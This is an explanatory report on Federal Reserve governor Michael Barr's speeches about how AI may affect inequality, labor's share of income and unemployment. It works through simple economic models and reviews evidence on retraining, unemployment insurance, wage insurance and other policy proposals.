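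AI could also make the industries that use it more concentrated, even if AI companies compete hard with one another. Barr cites Tania Babina and colleagues for the possibility that a few AI firms could dominate and their owners collect most of the returns. But their paper is mainly about companies in many industries that invested in AI before the generative AI boom. It found that these companies grew faster and the growth was concentrated among those that were already large. This is better evidence for another of Barr's concerns, that companies with less access to AI will fall steadily further behind, along with their employees.

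Competition among developers makes AI cheaper, which helps consumers and small businesses but also makes replacing workers with it more attractive. Barr acknowledged in July that competition alone would not reduce inequality.

### Who owns the wealth

Concentrated profits widen inequality because relatively few households own much stock. The 40 percent of households just below the richest tenth owned only 17 percent of publicly traded stock by value in the 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), a press account of Barr's Yale speech. These households hold much of their wealth in housing, which Barr said had grown in value more slowly than business equity.

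AI may already be widening wealth gaps by raising stock prices. CBS News attributed the stock market's strong gains in 2025 largely to investment in AI, and wealthier households gain most when stocks rise. This can happen even if AI replaces no workers or works less well than investors expect, although a market crash would reverse it.

Barr said in July that the richest tenth of households own 59 percent of US wealth, and in November he put their share at nearly three-quarters. The difference of some 15 percentage points does not reflect an actual rise over those four months.

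Part of the difference comes from the data. In November he used the Survey of Consumer Finances directly. In July he cited the Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts, which use that survey to divide up the national totals for household assets and debts. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the two sources define wealth somewhat differently. For example, the accounts include traditional pension rights, which the survey leaves out of net worth. Many middle-class households have these pensions, so including them lowers the richest households' share of wealth.

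But the accounts do not give 59 percent either. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 percent held 31.7 percent of wealth and the next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, or about 68 percent together, according to Wealth in America, a website that compiles the accounts. FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* gives the same figure for the top 1 percent and shows a rise of only 0.9 points over the previous year, so a sudden drop before July is very unlikely. Barr's 59 percent is probably a mistake or a figure for some other group. His July figure for the bottom half, less than 3 percent, matches the accounts.

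At Yale he also said the richest 1 percent held about a third of all wealth, or nearly $60 trillion. A household needed $16.3 million to be in that group, while the median household had $215,000.

### The labor share

The labor share connects what happens to wages with what happens to owners. It is the part of income from production that goes to workers as pay and benefits:

Labor share = pay and benefits ÷ total income from production

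Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60, so the labor share is 60 percent. The next year, total pay grows by 2 percent, to $61.20, and output by 4 percent, to $104. The labor share falls to about 58.8 percent (61.2 / 104). Workers earn more, but owners' income has grown by 7 percent, from $40 to $42.80. After ten years at the same rates, the labor share would be about 49 percent.

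Barr said at Yale that the US labor share had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent from World War II until 2001, when it began to fall. The decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. He said changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital explain part of the fall, but the share has still declined after adjusting for them.

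Official measures of the labor share differ in what they count. Barr's numbers appear to come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for nonfarm businesses, which leaves out government and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay. Another measure divides employees' pay alone by gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy and includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes. This measure usually comes out lower, partly because it counts none of what self-employed people earn as pay and partly because almost none of that rental value goes to workers. A lower number from it therefore doesn't mean the labor share has fallen further.

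The trend also depends partly on how the Bureau measures the income of the self-employed. If a plumber who owns a business makes $100,000, nobody can observe how much is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools. The Bureau estimates the pay by assuming that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that this method accounted for about a third of the decline in labor's share up to then.

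Barr named three explanations for the rest: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power for workers. *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence for the technology explanation. It found that when an industry's technology improves, its workers become more productive but its labor share falls. Concentration can lower the share if the companies that take over an industry spend less of their revenue on pay. The explanations also overlap. An employer who could replace workers with AI may be able to refuse them a raise without replacing anyone, so AI could weaken bargaining power before it causes many layoffs.

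Labor's share of income began falling around 2001, more than 20 years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have started the decline. It could have contributed to the steep fall of the past year, but displacement has been too small to be an obvious cause. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, suggests that AI may lower labor's share through investment instead. Money that might have built houses or factories now goes into data centers, which employ few people for the capital they use. He expects this to slow wage growth, but probably not to cause mass unemployment. If he is right, AI could reduce labor's share well before it can do most people's jobs.

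### If AI could do all work

McCrory described an extreme case in which labor's share of income falls by about 15 percentage points from 60 percent. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and labor's share tends toward zero.

A simplified version shows why. Let Q be the amount of computing power, L the number of workers, and α the computing power needed to do one worker's job. If each unit of computing power produces A, then output is:

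Y = A(Q + αL)

No employer will pay a worker more than it costs to have AI do the same job, so the wage is Aα and the labor share is αL / (Q + αL). Suppose a country's workers can do as much work as 60 units of computing power (αL = 60), and the country has 40 units of computing power (Q = 40). The labor share is then 60 percent. If computing power grows to 5,940 units, the labor share falls to 1 percent. Workers are no poorer, because the wage has not changed, but all the growth has gone to the owners of computers.

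The transition may be harder on workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) simulates an economy that starts with a labor share of 66 percent. If automation continues at its usual pace, output grows by about 2 percent a year and total wages nearly keep up. If machines learn to do every task within five years, wages collapse after about three, before machines can do everything, and growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. These two results differ in much the same way as Barr's gradual scenario and his jobless boom. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek argues that a small part of such rapid growth would be enough to compensate workers whose labor had lost its value.

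*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the assumption that AI can do all work. It proves that if some essential physical work can never be automated, labor's share of income stays above zero. In its main example, output depends on cognitive and physical work, and each earns a fixed share of income. If physical work earns 30 percent, workers keep that 30 percent however much computing power there is.

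However, that number comes from the type of equation, which assumes fixed shares. Barr's plumbers are a more realistic test. If people cannot easily do without plumbing, they will spend more of their income on it as everything else gets cheaper, and labor's share could even rise. But if they can easily switch to things that machines produce, labor's share will still fall toward zero, even if robots are never able to do plumbing.

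## What does Barr want governments and employers to do, and why can the Fed not do it?

Barr wants governments to invest in education, training and new jobs, and to consider competition and tax policy, before AI displaces many workers. He says the Federal Reserve cannot do this. Its main tool is the interest rate, which helps when employers have too few customers but not when they no longer need the skills unemployed people have. He doesn't propose a specific program or budget, or say what would trigger one.

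### What interest rates cannot fix

When the Fed cuts rates, borrowing gets cheaper, households and firms spend more, and employers hire to meet the demand. Barr said in New York that this can counter a downturn but cannot change the structural factors behind long-run employment. For example, a company that replaces its bookkeepers with software will not rehire them when it gets more customers.

Structural unemployment of this kind would raise the natural rate of unemployment, or u*, the lowest rate that can last without pushing inflation too high. A simple formula shows how. Let s be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. Unemployment then settles at:

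u = s / (s + f)

If s is 1.5 percent and f is 35 percent, unemployment settles at about 4.1 percent. If f falls to 25 percent because displaced workers need longer to retrain and change careers, unemployment settles at about 5.7 percent, even without a recession or more frequent job loss.

Barr described this kind of mismatch in Reykjavík. He said AI could also lower u* if it shifted the workforce toward groups with lower unemployment, such as college graduates. That looks less likely if AI keeps weakening entry-level hiring in the jobs graduates usually take.

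Nobody can observe u* directly, so if unemployment rose from 4.1 to 5.7 percent, the Fed would have to guess whether AI or weak spending was the cause. Cutting rates to fight a structural rise would mostly add to inflation, while mistaking a downturn for structural change would leave people out of work unnecessarily. The Fed has guessed wrong before. In early 2012 most of its policymakers put the long-run unemployment rate between 5.2 and 6 percent, but by late 2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent with inflation still below target.

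Barr is right that interest rates cannot restore an obsolete job, but they can affect how much income a worker loses with it. A displaced bookkeeper does much better if other employers are hiring. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men displaced in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent.

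Barr does not see the AI boom as a reason to cut interest rates. He expects heavy investment and lower household saving to push rates up, and thinks data centers' demand for electricity could add to inflation in the short run.

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, takes a "more bullish stance" on AI, according to Central Banking's *Unclear whether AI will reduce or heighten inequality*. Before he became chairman, Warsh argued in the Wall Street Journal that AI would be a significant force for lower inflation, which would leave more room for low interest rates. He has since appointed a task force on how AI may affect the economy, Reuters reported.

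### What Barr has asked for

In Reykjavík, Barr said that if AI spread gradually, governments would need to regulate it, match training to employers' changing needs and update some labor market rules. If it transformed the economy, they would have to find ways to share the gains and adapt to a world in which many people of prime working age worked less. He pointed out that such a society would have far more resources, but warned that displaced workers might lose their daily routines, social ties and sense of meaning, which a government check would not replace.

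In New York, Barr called for investment in creating jobs, training workers and connecting them with new jobs. He suggested rethinking the safety net only for the jobless boom scenario, in which the gains might otherwise go to a small group of "capital holders and AI superstars." At Yale, he again mentioned training, new jobs and help moving between occupations, IANS reported.

Barr gave his longest list of policy areas in July: education, job training, competition and tax. He said these were all for other policymakers to decide. He did not say which taxes should change or what rules AI companies should face.

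The Fed cannot carry out this list because Congress has told it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and has not given it power to tax or to fund schools. A governor could still describe what a good program would look like, but Barr stays general. He may be cautious because taking sides on taxes would make it easier for politicians to weigh in on interest rates.

He asks even less of employers. In Detroit he wanted businesses to prepare along with governments. In New York he said firms would have to retrain workers and managers would have to work out best practices, but he presented both as necessary to make AI productive. He did not say that firms owe anything to people whose jobs disappear.

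### The race between education and technology

Barr's case for education comes from *The Race between Education and Technology*, a 2008 book by the Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. They argue that new technology raises demand for skilled workers while schools raise the supply, and that the pay gap between skilled and other workers depends on which grows faster. In simplified form:

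Growth of the pay ratio = (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply) / σ

Here σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other, and Goldin and Katz estimate it at about 1.6. Suppose demand for graduates relative to other workers grows by 3 percent a year. If the relative supply of graduates grows by 4 percent, their pay advantage shrinks by about 0.6 percent a year. If supply growth slows to 2 percent, the advantage grows by about 0.6 percent a year.

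Fewer than one in ten American 18-year-olds finished high school in 1910, but about half did by 1940. Barr said this growth helped the country move away from agriculture, and that colleges later met the need for more specialized expertise. When the supply of college graduates grew more slowly after about 1980, their pay advantage widened. Barr thinks a crucial question for the next wave of change is whether people can get good, affordable education throughout their working lives.

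The history supports investing in education, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. High schools took about 30 years to spread, and they taught children who had not yet started work. A similar expansion would come too late for a 45-year-old claims processor. Goldin and Katz also studied technologies that mostly increased demand for what schools taught. AI is especially good at textbook knowledge, so more of the same schooling could leave graduates competing with it.

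Barr expects workers to need AI skills, such as managing agents and checking their results, but his "instinct" is that curiosity, flexibility, common sense and judgment will also be critical. Drawing on Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, he said people would need to ask insightful questions and tell sound reasoning from plausible nonsense. He thinks investing in relationships and the liberal arts will probably matter as much as technical training.

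Some evidence supports this. The economist David Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force between 1980 and 2012. But that growth came before generative AI, and it doesn't show that a liberal arts degree teaches social skills.

### Does retraining work?

Barr said in New York that the record of efforts to help workers through such transitions "is not encouraging." He cited *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a paper Katz wrote for the Kansas City Fed's 2025 conference in Jackson Hole. Evaluations of past programs show disappointing results for general training, conflicting results for aid to workers hurt by trade, and good results for some training tied to particular industries.

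The best US test of general training began in 2011, when researchers randomly assigned job seekers in 28 local areas to different levels of federal help. One group could get counseling and money for training, another only counseling, and a third only basic services such as job listings. After 30 months, counseling had raised earnings, but access to training money had added nothing. The test may understate the value of training, because many people in the counseling group found training elsewhere. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programs and found that average effects were near zero at first but grew after two or three years.

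Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports, offered much more, including long training courses and extended income support. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department estimated a net loss to society of about $54,000 per participant. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits.

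Benjamin Hyman, an economist at the New York Fed, reached a more hopeful conclusion. He compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones, which is close to a random experiment. Over ten years, workers who got into the program earned about $50,000 more in total. This is probably the better estimate, because people who choose long retraining may have worse prospects to begin with. But the participants' annual advantage had faded by the end of the decade, and AI could make new skills obsolete sooner.

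Equitable Growth (2026) found that Trade Adjustment Assistance also failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker in an area, government payments to individuals rose by about $58 per resident. Only 23 cents of that $58 came from the program. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, after Congress failed to renew it.

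The best results come from training for particular industries. Katz and three colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that screened applicants, taught skills for jobs local employers wanted to fill, and helped with problems such as transport. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent, mainly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations.

Governments can't simply scale this up for people displaced by AI. The programs select motivated applicants and mostly serve low-wage workers, who earn more in an entry-level technical job, while a laid-off programmer would take a large pay cut. Per Scholas, one of the most successful programs, trains people for computer support work, which AI may also automate.

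AI could improve the record of training programs by making them cheaper and better. Barr suggested in New York that if AI helps people learn, it might also help displaced workers acquire skills for new jobs. But even good training would not help workers much if no employer needed the skills.

The United States also spends little on training as a share of its economy and gets a poor return, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). These evaluations suggest that extra money would help more if it went to counseling and to training tied to actual vacancies than if it went to the existing mix of programs.

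### What firms say they will do

Barr is more optimistic about retraining by employers. In both Reykjavík and New York he cited New York Fed surveys in which many more firms planned to retrain their workers than to lay them off. The 2025 survey covered firms in New York and northern New Jersey. Only 1 percent of service firms reported laying off workers because of AI in the previous six months, down from 10 percent a year earlier. However, 13 percent expected to do so in the next six months.

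These plans are weak evidence that displaced workers will get help. A firm that teaches its accountants to use an AI assistant is retraining them for the jobs they already have. It has no reason to retrain workers it no longer needs, and training current staff does not help graduates it decides not to hire.

Firms may also not follow through on their plans to train workers. The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* (2025), which summarizes Lee, Soroushian and colleagues (2025) in *Proactively Developing and Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, reports that 82 percent of workers say their organizations have not offered AI training. Workers may overlook informal training, but the gap between firms' plans and what workers report is large.

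### Preparing before anyone knows who will need help

Barr's argument for acting early is strongest where help takes a long time to arrive. A student who chooses a degree now may not start work until about 2030. Legislatures need time to pass a law, and agencies then need time to hire staff and find good courses. If the jobless boom came quickly, a government that waited for clear evidence would still be designing its program while layoffs soared.

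But a government that acts early may train the wrong people for the wrong jobs. Ten years ago, a planner preparing for automation would probably have worried about truck drivers and might well have advised young people to learn to code. Yet the best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns young workers in fields including software development. Experts also did not fully foresee who would lose work because of trade, or how many, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

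Current forecasts could mislead planners too. The Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* cites an estimate that 6.1 million US clerical and administrative workers are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to find new jobs. A program designed for them might suit a receptionist in her fifties, but it would leave out a computer science graduate who cannot find a first job.

One way around this is to strengthen the safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason," as the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends. Workers then wouldn't have to prove that AI caused their layoff, which would often be impossible when a company reorganizes, moves work abroad and buys software in the same year.

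Unemployment insurance is the obvious place to start, but it needs fixing. Many eligible workers never apply because they find the rules confusing or the process too complicated, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, and the benefits may be too small or end too soon. If a state replaces half of a worker's pay, up to $600 a week, a clerk who earned $800 a week gets $400, but a programmer who earned $2,400 gets $600, only a quarter of their former pay.

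Unemployment insurance would also miss many of the people for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. Applicants usually need recent earnings, so a graduate who can't find a job gets nothing. Helping that group would take other measures, such as subsidized first jobs or apprenticeships.

Governments could also write the rules now and start spending only if conditions worsen. In *AI Disruption Plan*, Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose a national minimum for unemployment benefits with automatic triggers. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring assistance that could expand as AI affects more workers, along with better data on job changes.

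This is a good way to handle Barr's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, but how well it works depends heavily on the trigger. A trigger based on the overall unemployment rate would have missed the decline in entry-level hiring, because that decline is concentrated in a small part of the workforce. A trigger tied to a particular occupation would detect more of these declines but also produce more false alarms.

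### Proposals with more detail

The Brookings framework has four parts. "Brakes" slow automation to give people time to adjust, such as an Illinois law that prevents community colleges from replacing teachers with AI. "Steers" influence what employers and workers choose. "Buffers" reduce the harm from lost work, such as a proposed right to retraining in New Jersey. "Shifts" change the role of work or who owns the wealth AI creates, such as a four-day week or a public wealth fund.

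Barr's requests are mostly buffers, since Brookings includes training in that category. He doesn't ask for brakes, which can protect jobs but harm customers. Illinois, for example, bars AI from replacing mental health professionals, which protects therapists but may leave people who can't afford one without help. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted measures over sweeping intervention because AI's effects will be uneven.

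Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want to steer AI toward making workers more valuable. According to Brookings, they would use government purchasing, public and private investment, and tax changes that treat labor and capital more equally. Acemoglu and two other colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent but software and equipment at about 5 percent.

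Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $110 with software before tax. If the worker is taxed at 25 percent and the software at 5 percent, the costs become $125 and $115.50, so the firm automates even though the worker was cheaper before tax. Equal tax rates would remove that distortion without requiring officials to judge individual AI systems. Subsidies for "pro-worker" AI are harder to design, because the same assistant can help one office serve more customers and another cut staff.

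The economist Robert Litan proposes insuring workers against disruption from AI, and *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* gives the details and costs. He has long supported a related idea, wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. In 2005, he and two colleagues proposed covering half the lost pay, up to $10,000 a year for two years, at a cost of about $3.5 billion a year.

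AI could raise that cost considerably. If it displaced a million more workers a year and their new jobs paid $15,000 less on average, covering half the loss would cost $7.5 billion a year for each year's group of displaced workers, or about $15 billion a year once two groups were receiving benefits at the same time.

Wage insurance also answers part of a conservative objection. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that earlier aid did little for workers, raised costs for society and could idle millions of people. Wage insurance pays only people who have found work. Hyman and two colleagues found that a version for older workers hurt by trade raised employment and earnings and roughly paid for itself. Wage insurance would do much less in a jobless boom, because workers might not find even a lower-paid job.

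Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* makes nearly the same argument about timing as Barr, that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses is no excuse for inaction. But it proposes five policies to enact now, while Barr asks society to "begin to consider" what to do.

The only source Barr cited for his July list of policy fields was Gene Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues there that people can still decide what AI does to work if they put human well-being and dignity first. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) makes full employment the goal. He criticizes universal basic income as a way to accept permanent joblessness and is also skeptical of newer plans to pay every American an "AI dividend."

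The cost of a basic income supports his caution for now. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 260 million US adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, and most of that would go to people who still had jobs. In Barr's jobless boom, payments to everyone would make more sense because the economy could afford far more and fewer people would have wages to live on. Sperling's goal would be much harder to reach, because governments would have to create or subsidize jobs that employers no longer needed people to do.
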